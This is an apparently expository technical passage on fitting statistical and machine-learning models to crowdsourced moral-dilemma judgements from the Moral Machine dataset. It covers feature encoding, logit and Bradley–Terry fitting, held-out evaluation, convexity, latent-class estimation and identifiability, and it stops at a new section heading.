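# Fitting computational models to crowdsourced human moral judgements

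## The data, the prediction task and how fit is measured

A computational model of moral judgement is a formula or program that takes a description of a moral dilemma and predicts what people will choose. Moral psychologists have long worked with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They have usually put such cases to tens or hundreds of subjects, changing one feature at a time. Researchers who put dilemmas on public websites now have millions of answers, enough to fit models in which many features affect the prediction at once, and to test those models on answers not used in the fitting.

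Some of this work is psychological research into which features of a situation influence people's judgements, and how strongly. Other work is meant to guide machines. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, fitted a model to each of 1.3 million respondents so that a self-driving car could, in an emergency, act on something like their combined vote. For either purpose, it matters what kind of success a model has had. It may predict answers well even though quite different parameters would have predicted them equally well, in which case little can be concluded from the parameters. Or the parameters may be well determined but describe only how people click through an online game, which need not match any moral preference they would still hold a week later.

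### The Moral Machine

Most large-scale fitting uses the dataset from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer and cannot abstain or declare a tie, which critics object to. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million answers from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

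That makes about 17 answers per person. The figure of 14, which also appears in the literature, comes from an earlier extract of 18.3 million answers that Noothigattu and colleagues used. The number of answers varied widely between people, because the site served dilemmas in sessions of thirteen and visitors could leave partway through or play as many sessions as they liked. Researchers who want more data per person can select the heavy users. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, keeps only respondents with 100 to 500 answers and screens out bots.

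The dilemmas use twenty character types: man, woman, elderly man, elderly woman, boy, girl, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, homeless person, criminal, large man, large woman, male and female versions of an executive, an athlete and a doctor, and a dog and a cat. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the program generating the dilemmas follows a plan for twelve of the thirteen in a session, with two for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, female against male, younger against older, fitter against less fit, higher against lower social standing, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth mixes characters freely. In a gender dilemma, every female character on one side faces her male counterpart on the other, with one to five characters on each side. In a dilemma about numbers, the program puts the same group on both sides and then adds extra characters to one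 of them.

The program also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether both groups are pedestrians or one is in the car, and whether the pedestrians cross on a green light, on a red light or with no signal. Passengers have no legal status, and the two groups are never both passengers, since that would require a second car.

There are about 26 million possible planned dilemmas, spread very unevenly over the six contrasts. Age has 461 line-ups, which make 8,298 dilemmas across the 18 combinations of circumstances, while numbers has 1,168,629 line-ups and about 21 million dilemmas. Every session includes two dilemmas from each contrast, so each contrast receives roughly six million of the 40 million answers. As a result, an age dilemma has over 700 answers on average, while most of the possible dilemmas about numbers have none. Any method of splitting or scoring these data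 has to account for that imbalance.

The respondents were volunteers who found the site for themselves. About 586,000 of them gave demographic details in an optional survey. Awad and colleagues report that 27% of these were women; most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the team compared their American respondents with census data, they found that men and young people were overrepresented. Reweighting the answers to match the census left the direction and order of the estimated preferences unchanged, apart from the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting assumes, as the team concede, that the women who played resemble the women who did not. It also doesn't correct a predictive model's test score, since the answers used for fitting and testing come from the same self-selected pool.

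### From a dilemma to a probability

To fit a model, researchers first turn each outcome into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each of the twenty character types has a place in the list, which holds the number of characters of that type the outcome saves. An outcome that saves one girl and two old men has a 1 in the girl's place, a 2 in the old man's place and zeros for the other types. Further entries record whether the group is in the car and whether it is crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues used 23 entries: the twenty counts, one entry each for position and legality, and the total number of characters. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, started with 24 entries and compressed them into 18 more abstract features, such as "old" or "female", which several characters share.

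The total number of characters is the sum of the twenty character counts. In a model that adds up weighted entries, raising the weight of every character by some amount and lowering the weight on the total by the same amount therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. As a result, how much of a girl's value comes from her being a girl and how much from her being one more life cannot be determined from the answers alone.

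The model that most of this research starts from is the logit choice model. It gives each feature a utility weight, a number that measures how much the feature adds to the value of an outcome. The value of outcome A is then the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its weight:

V(A) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

and the probability that a respondent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two values:

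P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))))

Suppose that a girl has a weight of 1.3 and an old man a weight of 0.3, and that the car must kill either one girl or two old men. Saving the girl has a value of 1.3, and saving the two men has a value of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula turns the difference of 0.7 into a probability of about 0.67 that a respondent saves the girl. With four old men the probability falls to 0.52, and with five it falls to 0.45, so the model then predicts that the respondent will save the men. These weights are illustrative, but they are close to those from one of the supplementary fits in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which gave 1.29 for a girl and 0.26 for an old man. That fit also included terms for combinations of characters.

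The model weights circumstances in the same way. If crossing on a red light carries a weight of −1 and the girl is crossing on red, the difference in the first case becomes −0.3 and her chance of being saved falls to 0.43.

The example assumes that each entry counts the characters of a given type. In their earlier conference paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths define each entry as a yes-or-no marker for whether a character type is present. Under that definition, two old men count the same as one, so the difference becomes 1.0 and the probability of saving the girl rises to 0.73.

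The logit choice model gives a probability, even though each respondent picks one outcome, because it is a random utility model. Models of this kind assume that a respondent adds random noise to the value of each outcome and chooses the one with the higher total. The noise stands for everything the features leave out, such as differences between people, passing moods and misread icons. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is the logistic formula above. If it follows the normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues chose. Under either assumption, the weights have meaning only relative to the amount of noise. Doubling every weight while the noise stays the same keeps the ranking of outcomes but means that respondents choose the higher-valued outcome more often.

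The same logit model is also called the Bradley–Terry model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses it under that name to produce one vector of 24 weights for each of 137 countries.

### Finding the weights

Fitting means searching for the weights under which the observed answers would have been most probable. Take the girl and the two old men again. With the weights above, the model gives a probability of 0.67 to a respondent who saves the girl and 0.33 to one who saves the men. The logarithms of these numbers are −0.40 and −1.10. Adding up such logarithms over all the answers in the data gives the log-likelihood:

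log L(w) = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here p is the model's probability that the respondent saves the group on the left, and y is 1 if the respondent did so and 0 if not. The total is never above zero, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the weights that bring it closest. If the data contained only this dilemma, and 67 of 100 respondents saved the girl, the best fit would set the difference in value to log(67/33), or about 0.71. With millions of different dilemmas, no set of weights can match every observed share, so the best fit is the set with the highest total across all responses. Fitting a logit choice model in this way is logistic regression. Neural networks usually train on the same quantity with its sign reversed, called cross-entropy.

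A flexible model can raise its likelihood by fitting noise in the data. Statisticians have traditionally guarded against this by penalizing each parameter, as the Akaike information criterion does, but the penalty has little effect when the dataset is very large. Agrawal and colleagues compared a logit model of 22 parameters with a neural network of over three thousand, on 15.2 million answers to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The penalty for the network's extra parameters comes to less than a thousandth of a point per answer. Researchers therefore check for overfitting more directly, by fitting the model on one part of the data, the training set (often 80%), and scoring it on the rest, the test set.

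### Accuracy, AUC and the empirical ceiling

Held-out accuracy, the most common score, is the share of test answers that a model predicts correctly. The model's prediction is the outcome to which it assigns the higher probability. Accuracy is easy to understand but discards a lot of information, as a simple example from Agrawal and colleagues shows. Suppose 90 of the 100 people who see dilemma A save the group on the left, and 60 of the 100 who see dilemma B do. The table scores three imaginary models on these 200 answers.

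| Predicted probability of saving the left group | Accuracy | AUC | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 in A, 0.60 in B | 75% | 0.70 | −99.8 |
| 0.51 in A, 0.51 in B | 75% | 0.50 | −136.7 |
| 0.60 in A, 0.90 in B | 75% | 0.30 | −153.6 |

All three models predict "left" every time and get 150 answers right. Only the model in the top row has the right probabilities. The middle one gives every dilemma the same probability, and the bottom one ranks the dilemmas in the wrong order. AUC (area under the curve) distinguishes the three models. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly drawn answer of "left" than to a randomly drawn answer of "right", with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would stay the same if a model pushed all its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing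 their order, but the log-likelihood would change.

The table also shows a limit on the accuracy of any model that ignores who is answering. Respondents who faced the same dilemma disagreed, but such a model must make the same prediction for all of them. It does best by predicting the majority answer, which is correct for 90 answers in A and 60 in B, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% however large it is or however many answers it trains on. In general, this empirical ceiling is the average of the majority's share in each dilemma, weighted by the dilemma's number of answers. The ceiling is needed to interpret raw accuracy, because a score of 74% is nearly perfect when the maximum is 75%. Disagreement also keeps the best possible AUC below 1 (it is 0.70 in the example).

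Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling for their Moral Machine data at about 80% by using the observed share for each dilemma as the prediction. They note that this calculation, unlike their models' scores, is not out of sample, which makes the estimate too high. A dilemma with a single answer has a "majority" of 100%, whatever most people would choose. If 60% of the population would save the left group but only three people have seen the dilemma, this method scores 76% on average, although the true limit is 60%. Because many Moral Machine dilemmas have only a handful of answers, some of the gap between a good model and the estimated ceiling is probably an artifact of small samples.

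The ceiling applies only to models that treat all respondents alike. How much a model could exceed it by knowing who is answering depends on why respondents disagree. In dilemma B, 60 people might always save the left group and 40 might never do so, in which case a model that knew each person's preference could reach 100%. Alternatively, each of the 100 people might have a 60% chance of choosing left on any given day, in which case the limit would stay at 60% even for a model that knew who was answering. The Moral Machine data cannot directly distinguish these cases because visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice.

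### What to hold out

A test score depends on how the researchers divided the data.

The simplest way to create a test set is to set aside answers at random. The score then measures how well the model predicts missing answers for people and dilemmas that also appear in the training set. For the age dilemmas, which have hundreds of answers each, a program that only memorised the majority choice would score very well. Kim and colleagues used a more targeted version of this split, fitting their model on each respondent's first eight answers and predicting the remaining five. This tests whether the weights inferred from a person's earlier choices also predict their later ones.

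Holding out whole respondents tests how well the model predicts the judgements of people whose data were not used to fit it. A model with separate weights for each person has none for a new respondent and must use group-level estimates, so it loses the advantage of fitting individuals. The held-out respondents are still volunteers of the same sort, so testing whether the model holds for people who would never visit such a site requires a different sample.

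The remaining option is to set aside whole dilemmas and all their answers. The model then can't rely on memorising and has to work out an unfamiliar combination from its parts. Agrawal and colleagues sorted the dilemmas by number of answers, took them in groups of five, and put four from each group in the training set and one in the test set, so that both sets had a similar mix of common and rare dilemmas.

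Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, had the same aim but used a different method. From 5.4 million answers by people who had filled in the survey, they reserved 1.7 million "unique scenarios" for validation, to keep information from leaking between the training and validation sets. If "unique" means that a dilemma occurs only once, the validation set is not representative of the full data. It would heavily over-represent contrasts with huge numbers of possible line-ups, such as more lives against fewer, and contain few dilemmas about age, fitness or gender. Preferences about numbers are among the strongest in the Moral Machine data and those about gender among the weaker ones, so this set may well be easier to predict than a random one.

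### Individual answers and shares

The measures so far score a model on individual answers. A model can also predict what share of people will choose each outcome, but doing well at one task does not guarantee doing well at the other. A model that predicts exactly 60% for dilemma B has the share right but will still be wrong about 40 of the hundred respondents. A model that predicts 51% guesses individual answers equally well but estimates public opinion poorly. The right target depends on how the model will be used. An assistant that acts for one person needs that person's answer, while a policymaker who wants to know how divided the public is needs the share.

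Calibration is the natural check for predicted shares. Among dilemmas where the model gives a choice a probability of 0.7, about 70% of the answers should be that choice. Agrawal and colleagues plotted their neural network's predictions against the observed shares and found a line of best fit with a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001. The predicted probabilities matched the shares almost exactly on average, but there could still be sizeable errors in particular dilemmas.

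The observed shares can be wrong too. In one dilemma the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of the 649 answers were to let the humans die. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 closely similar dilemmas, in which the share ranged from 11.3% to 25.5%. Chance cannot produce a gap of that size with 649 independent answers. The paper treats it as noise, but a script that repeatedly submitted the same answer seems a more likely cause. The neural network, which had learned from all the neighbouring dilemmas, predicted a share of 16.8%. That is almost certainly closer to what people think, even though it counts as a large error when measured against the recorded share.

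## Theory: which models can be fitted reliably and why non-convex objectives cause trouble

Researchers usually find the best-fitting parameters by minimising the negative log-likelihood, sometimes with a penalty added. This quantity is called the objective. The search starts somewhere and moves downhill, and the shape of the objective determines whether it reaches the best parameters or gets stuck on the way. The logit choice model has an objective shaped like a single bowl, but many of the richer models that researchers fit to moral judgements do not.

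### The midpoint test

A continuous objective f is convex if, for any two settings a and b of the parameters, its value halfway between them is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends:

f((a + b)/2) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2

A downhill search cannot get stuck on such a function. Suppose it stopped at a setting a, with nothing lower nearby, while a better setting b lay further off. By the inequality, the point halfway between a and b would be lower than a. So would the point halfway between a and that midpoint, and repeated halving would give lower points arbitrarily close to a, which contradicts the assumption that there were none nearby.

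To apply the test to the logit choice model, take the entries of the chosen outcome minus those of the rejected one, and call this list d. The difference in value is z = w·d, meaning each entry of d times its weight, added up. One answer then contributes the following to the objective, where σ is the logistic function:

−log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

This is 0.13 at z = 2 and 2.13 at z = −2, an average of 1.13. Halfway between, at z = 0, it is 0.69, so the function passes the test at these points. It passes everywhere because its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive, so the curve always bends upwards. Since z is linear in the weights, its value halfway between two sets of weights is halfway between its values at the ends, so the inequality holds for the weights too. The inequality still holds when the function is summed over all the answers.

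The proof for the probit model, in which the noise is normal, has the same structure. Each answer contributes −log Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If r is the normal density divided by Φ, the second derivative of log Φ is −r(z + r). This is negative for every z, because r is always positive and is larger than |z| when z is negative. Functions like σ and Φ, whose logarithms always bend downwards, are called log-concave. Noothigattu and colleagues used this property to fit a separate model to each respondent efficiently.

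"Linear" here means linear in the weights. A researcher can add an entry for a girl crossing on red, or for the square of the number of characters, and the objective stays convex because each new entry gets its own weight. A logit model can therefore become fairly elaborate without losing the guarantee.

Even when the fitting procedure is guaranteed to find the best weights, those weights may describe people badly. Suppose a third of the population ranks three outcomes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a model with one utility per outcome always implies a consistent ranking, so it cannot reproduce such a cycle. Fitted to this population, it would give all three outcomes the same utility and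 predict 50% for every pair.

### Fourteen answers and 23 features

A convex objective need not have a lowest point. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 answers per person and 23 features. For one person, let d₁ to d₁₄ be the lists of feature differences between the chosen and rejected outcomes, and let w be the weights to be fitted. Unless some of these lists are linear combinations of the others, the equations w·d₁ = 1, …, w·d₁₄ = 1 have a solution, because there are more unknown weights than equations. This is true even if the person clicked at random.

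With these weights, every chosen outcome scores exactly 1 more than the rejected one, and the logit model gives the 14 answers a log-likelihood of −4.39. Doubling the weights raises it to −1.78, multiplying them by five to −0.09, and by ten to −0.0006. The log-likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximise it.

Some weights can diverge to infinity even when the model cannot fit every answer. If a respondent saves the humans in both of her human-against-pet dilemmas and sees no animals in the others, lowering her weights for dogs and cats makes those two answers more probable and leaves the probabilities of the rest unchanged, so the fit improves however low the weights go. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, where each object has its own utility, the utility of an object that wins every comparison also diverges. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which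 Ford proved in 1957. Finite and unique estimates exist if and only if, however one divides the objects into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

The fitting program still returns finite weights, because it stops after a set number of steps or once the improvements become tiny. The size of the weights then depends on the stopping rule. This matters for any method that averages individuals' weights, as the voting-based system does, because the people whose weights grew largest before the program stopped have the most influence on the average.

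The usual fix is to add a penalty on large weights, such as a constant times the sum of their squares (a ridge penalty). The penalised objective is still convex and has exactly one minimum, so it gives a single set of weights even though the character counts and their total are redundant. In Bayesian terms, the best weights under a ridge penalty are the most probable ones given the data and a normal prior centred on zero. Fang and colleagues describe another prior that has the same effect as adding made-up comparisons to the data.

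With so few answers, though, the strength of the penalty largely determines the size of the weights. Suppose a model has a single feature, and in all 14 answers the respondent chose the option with one unit more of it. With a penalty of ½w², the best weight is 1.87, and the model gives the next such choice a probability of 0.87. With the same answers and a penalty a tenth as strong, the weight is 3.63 and the probability 0.97. A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids an arbitrary choice of penalty by estimating the prior from all respondents together, but its objective is no longer convex. Models of the pooled data rarely face the problem, since among millions of answers nearly every feature sometimes favours the option that was rejected.

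### Latent classes

Researchers who expect a few distinct types of respondent can fit a latent class model. If class h makes up a share πₕ of the population, and Lₕ is the probability of a person's answers under that class's weights, the person contributes this to the log-likelihood:

log(π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₖLₖ)

Each Lₕ is a product of logistic functions, so its logarithm would split into a sum of well-behaved terms. The proof of convexity fails here because the logarithm of a sum does not split in this way.

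Suppose half the respondents answer A four times and the other half answer B four times. The model has two equally sized classes, and a class with weight w chooses A with probability σ(w). With weights of +2 and −2, each respondent's answers have probability ½(0.881⁴ + 0.119⁴) = 0.301, so the log-likelihood is −1.20 per respondent. Swapping the two weights gives the same value. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so each respondent's four answers have probability 1/16 and the log-likelihood falls to −2.77. The objective is the negative log-likelihood, which is 1.20 at both ends and 2.77 at the midpoint, so it fails the midpoint test for convexity.

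The same argument works for any number of classes. Relabelling the classes doesn't change the fit, so a solution with five distinct classes has 120 equally good versions. Averaging them makes the classes identical, which is equivalent to a single logit model. If the objective were convex, this average would fit at least as well as the original solution, so dividing people into classes could never improve on the single model.

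The copies are harmless because they all describe the same population, but a downhill search can also get stuck in a solution that fits worse. For instance, with three types of people and three classes, two classes may split one type while the third averages the other two types. Any small change then makes the fit worse, although a large rearrangement would improve it.

### Learned features, networks and group distributions

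Models that learn their own features run into a similar difficulty. Compressing characters into abstract features such as "old" keeps the utility linear as long as the researcher fixes in advance which characters count as old. If the model has to learn that too, it multiplies one unknown number by another. Let the value of an outcome be a·w·x, where a is how strongly a character expresses the feature and w is the weight on the feature. The settings a = 2, w = 1 and a = −2, w = −1 make identical predictions, as does any other pair whose product is 2, such as a = 4, w = 0.5. But halfway between the first two settings, a and w are both zero and the feature has no effect on the prediction. Such a model can predict well, but its weight on "old" can't be interpreted until a further rule fixes the scale and sign of the feature.

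Neural networks stack many such products, with nonlinear functions in between. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, and a layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. Two training runs will almost never end with the same weights, and they can arrive at different functions that fit about equally well. This is usually tolerable for prediction, because researchers can test on held-out answers whether a run has ended badly. But it means they can't read moral preferences directly from a network's weights.

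Hierarchical models cause a different problem. Suppose that each person's weight wᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Each person then adds two terms to the objective:

(wᵢ − m)²/(2v) + ½ log v

If v is known, the second term is a constant and the first is convex in wᵢ and m. If v is unknown, the objective has no minimum. Setting everyone's weight to m makes the first term zero, and shrinking v then lowers the second term without limit, however badly the identical weights fit the answers. The second term is −2.3 per person at v = 0.01 and −4.6 at v = 0.0001. With many features, v becomes a covariance matrix, which also describes how people's weights vary together, and the same problem occurs. Statisticians therefore average over all possible values of the individual weights instead of choosing the single best combination. This average is a continuous version of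 the sum over latent classes, so its logarithm is not guaranteed to have a single peak when the variance is unknown.

### Learning how much a policymaker cares about inequality

Another family of models describes how a decision-maker weighs the interests of several people. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, studied the weighted power mean. If an action gives person i a positive utility uᵢ, and the decision-maker gives that person a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, its welfare is:

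M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls the curvature. At p = 1, M is the weighted sum of the utilities, the utilitarian standard. As p falls, the worst-off count for more, until at minus infinity only the lowest utility matters. At p = 0, M is the limit of the formula, a weighted product of the utilities.

Suppose someone must choose between utilities of (9, 1) and (4, 4) for two people with equal weights. The equal option scores 4 at every p, while the unequal option scores 5 at p = 1 and 3 at p = 0. The options tie at p = ½, so, apart from any noise, someone who chooses (4, 4) has a p below ½. The task is to infer p, and possibly the weights, from many such choices. To model noisy choices, Pardeshi and colleagues multiply the difference in log M by a parameter that measures how consistent the choices are, then apply a logistic function.

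They prove that, with p fixed, the loss for a single comparison is quasiconvex in the weights. This is weaker than convexity and means that the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is no higher than the larger of the losses at those settings. A sum of quasiconvex functions need not be quasiconvex, so the result does not extend to a dataset with many comparisons. It follows from the formula that p = 0 is an exception, because log M is then linear in the weights and the problem reduces to logistic regression with non-negative weights.

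Pardeshi and colleagues use an example to show why p itself is hard to fit. As p rises, the preferred option can switch back and forth, up to five times for six people with equal weights. In their example, a p above 6 reproduces the answers to two comparisons, but a gradient-based search can stop between 3 and 4, where the model gets at least one wrong. They do not establish what kinds of minima the full objective has.

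Their statistical results are stronger. For d people with unknown weights, the number of comparisons needed to learn a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best one in the family grows only in proportion to d log d. But these results assume that the computer finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the data. In practice, Pardeshi and colleagues try 71 values of p between −3.5 and 3.5. For each value, they run gradient descent on the weights from d + 1 starting points. Each of the first d gives a different person almost all the weight, and the last is in the middle of these extremes.

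They tested the procedure on utilities that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in a food donation service. The choices were simulated, so the true parameters were known. With many noisy comparisons and a true p of −1.62, the fitted model predicted new choices about as well as the true parameters did. But the estimates of p, which describes the decision-maker's attitude to inequality, were less stable than when the program was given welfare scores directly, possibly because the loss hardly changes with p when p is negative. A model could therefore predict choices well without estimating p well. The tests did not include moral dilemmas or real decisions by a policymaker.

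### Searching for rules

A lexicographic model ranks features and sets a preferred direction for each. One such rule is to save the younger person and, if the ages are equal, the healthier one. The model has no numerical weights to adjust and there are no intermediate steps between two orders, so fitting it means searching a finite list of rules. Seven features allow 7! × 2⁷ = 645,120 rules, which a computer can try one by one, but 23 features allow about 2 × 10²⁹, which is too many.

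If some rule agrees with all of a person's answers, a greedy algorithm can find one quickly. It chooses a feature that contradicts none of the answers, puts it at the top of the order, discards the answers that feature decides and repeats the process with the rest. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2010), in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, proved that if a consistent rule exists, there is also one with the chosen feature at the top, so the algorithm never has to undo a choice. They considered six classes of rules, which differ in whether the order and the preferred directions may depend on more important features, and the greedy method works for five of them.

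Real respondents contradict themselves, so the task becomes finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes. Booth and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete for all six classes, which is generally taken to mean that no algorithm can solve every large case quickly. Even a single pair of contradictory answers can make their greedy algorithm stop without a result.

This is a worst-case result about large numbers of features, and moral surveys often have few. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tried every rule on the seven features of their Life Jacket survey and matched 79.8% of people's choices on average. Repeated runs of a randomised greedy search that tolerates mistakes matched 78.2%. The greedy search predicted only 62.2% of held-out choices, so the shortage of answers per person seems to have reduced accuracy far more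 than the imperfect search did.

Choosing weights to maximise accuracy directly is also a discrete problem, even with linear utility. A small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improving the weights. When a prediction does flip, the accuracy jumps. Logistic regression avoids this by replacing the count of mistakes with a smooth convex loss, a strategy known as convex relaxation. However, when the model is wrong about how people choose, the weights with the best log-likelihood may not give the best accuracy.

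The same relaxation can replace a lexicographic search. With three yes-or-no features, weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a lexicographic rule exactly, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it. A logit model can therefore represent the rule, but if it is fitted without a penalty to perfectly consistent answers, the weights grow without bound.

### How far the remedies help

The standard method for latent classes is expectation–maximisation (EM), which replaces one hard problem with a series of easy ones. It starts with a guess at each class's share and weights. It then calculates the probability that each person belongs to each class:

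rₕ = πₕLₕ / (π₁L₁ + … + πₖLₖ)

Next, it refits each class by logistic regression, weighting each person's answers by these probabilities, and updates the shares. Every refit is a convex problem. The two steps alternate until the estimates stop changing, and the likelihood never falls.

In the example with two equal classes, suppose that EM starts with weights of +0.1 and −0.1. Four A answers are then e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as probable under the first class as under the second, so a respondent who gave them has a 60% probability of belonging to the first class. Of the answers now attributed to that class, 60% are A, and its refitted weight is 0.4. The next two rounds give 1.6 and 6.4. The weight keeps quadrupling because each half of the population is perfectly consistent, which again leaves the weights unbounded. The log-likelihood approaches −0.69. If both classes start with the same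 weight, however, every respondent is equally likely to belong to either class. Both weights become zero in the first round and stay there, at a log-likelihood of −2.77.

The solution EM reaches thus depends on where it starts. The documentation of one latent class program, *hyreg2* (2026), warns that EM may stop at parameters other than the true ones and advises running it from several starting values. *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods* (2014) recommends keeping the run with the highest likelihood and using more starts for models with more classes, which are likely to have more local optima. No number of starts guarantees finding the best solution. If one start in ten leads to it, 25 independent starts will all miss it about 7% of the time, and this rises to about 60% if only one start in fifty does.

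Better starting points can help more than additional random ones. Research on choices between products or modes of transport offers several ways to find them. One method, which *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) attributes to Kenneth Train, divides the dataset into as many parts as there are classes and fits an ordinary logit model to each part. Another starts from the solution for a model with one fewer class. *Semi-nonparametric Latent Class Choice Model with a Flexible Class Membership Component* (2020) combines random starts, clustering and solutions from smaller models, estimates each model 25 times, and reports how much the log-likelihood varies between runs. *A two-step estimator for multilevel latent class analysis with covariates* (2023) begins by clustering the respondents, and notes that refined starts often outperform random ones even in simpler models.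 The advantage of refined starts has not been tested on moral dilemmas.

Two runs may reach the same log-likelihood and still divide people into different classes. A researcher who wants to interpret the weights as describing types of respondent should therefore match up the classes from the best few runs and compare their weights.

Priors keep weights finite and a group variance above zero, but they don't usually remove the separate minima. In the two-class example, a ridge penalty would keep the weights finite, but the swapped solution would remain. A prior that differs between the classes can favour one solution over the other, provided the researcher has grounds for the difference.

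Posterior sampling draws many settings of the weights, in proportion to their probability given the answers and the prior, rather than returning one best setting. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the weights are, which is especially useful when each person gave only a few answers. Fang and colleagues review several samplers for the Bradley–Terry model, where suitable priors produce a single peak. With latent classes, a sampler may stay near one peak and never visit a better one. If it moves freely between the two labellings in the example, half its draws will be near (+2, −2) and half near (−2, +2). Averaging them gives (0, 0), the setting that fits terribly, so researchers have to relabel the draws before averaging them.

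Some latent class problems become convex if the researcher lists the possible weight vectors in advance and estimates only their shares. Each Lₕ in the sum is then a known number, and the logarithm of a weighted sum of known numbers is concave in the shares. The class labels are also no longer interchangeable, because each class has fixed weights. But the list can become too long to use, since ten candidate values for each of 23 weights make 10²³ combinations. The method therefore suits surveys with three or four features, or cases where theory suggests a short list of types.

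### Can the classes be recovered at all?

Even a perfect search cannot recover parameters that the data do not determine. Suppose that each respondent answers only one question. In a given dilemma, people with weights w choose A with probability q, and people with the opposite weights choose it with probability 1 − q. If 70% of the population has weights w and 30% has the opposite weights, the overall probability of A is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. If instead 40% have weights w and the other 60% choose between the options with equal probability, the overall probability is again 0.3 + 0.4q, and this holds in every dilemma. More data of this kind therefore cannot show whether a minority holds opposite values or a majority answers at random.

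A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different probabilities, except when the parameters differ only in how the classes are labelled. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that mixtures of logit models are identifiable from single answers under a condition on the spread of the features, once all-zero weights and exactly opposite weights are ruled out. The dilemmas must also vary. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) notes that if everyone answers the same yes-or-no question once, even two classes cannot be told apart, and that one solution is to collect repeated answers from the same person. Consistent with this, the EM weights in the two-class example stay at their starting values when each person gives one answer instead of four.

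Theorists have also studied mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, in which each type of person has a separate utility for every object on a fixed list. Fang and colleagues report that Zhao and Xia found two different mixtures with the same choice probabilities, so the model is not strictly identifiable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, showed that mixtures of two types are generically identifiable, meaning that such ambiguity occurs only on a set of parameters of measure zero. Fang and colleagues add the conditions that there are at least five objects and that the data include every pair. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for choices from sets of options and leaves the case of more than two types open.

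Rankings are more informative than choices between pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best alternative, then the best of those left, and so on. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), with at least four alternatives, a mixture of two types is identifiable if people rank their top three, or if they rank their top two and also compare pairs. With more types, strict identifiability can still fail, as *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proved. For complete rankings of ten alternatives, the thresholds in Fang and colleagues' survey imply that strict identifiability fails with six or more types, while generic identifiability holds for up to 24.

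These theorems apply only loosely to moral data. Visitors to the Moral Machine only choose between two outcomes, which is the less informative format, but each visitor normally answers several questions, and a researcher can assume that the same weights lie behind all of them. The closest parallel is conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options with randomly varied features. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) notes that mixtures with yes-or-no outcomes are generally unidentifiable, but argues that repeated answers, randomised features, an informative prior and data on respondents' characteristics should ease the problem in conjoint surveys. It offers no formal proof, though its method recovered the true coefficients in simulations. The Moral Machine has the repeated answers and randomised features, and hundreds of thousands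 of its visitors also supplied demographic details. A researcher could run a similar check by simulating respondents with known weights on the actual Moral Machine dilemmas, at 13 answers each, and seeing whether the fitted classes match the simulated ones.

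## Models of the pooled Moral Machine answers

A pooled model treats all respondents as one population and predicts how their choices vary with the dilemma. Pooling makes up for the small number of answers per person, because millions of answers together determine the weights of a simple logit model very precisely. However, those weights describe the respondents as a group and may fit few of them individually.

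### Average effects of single attributes

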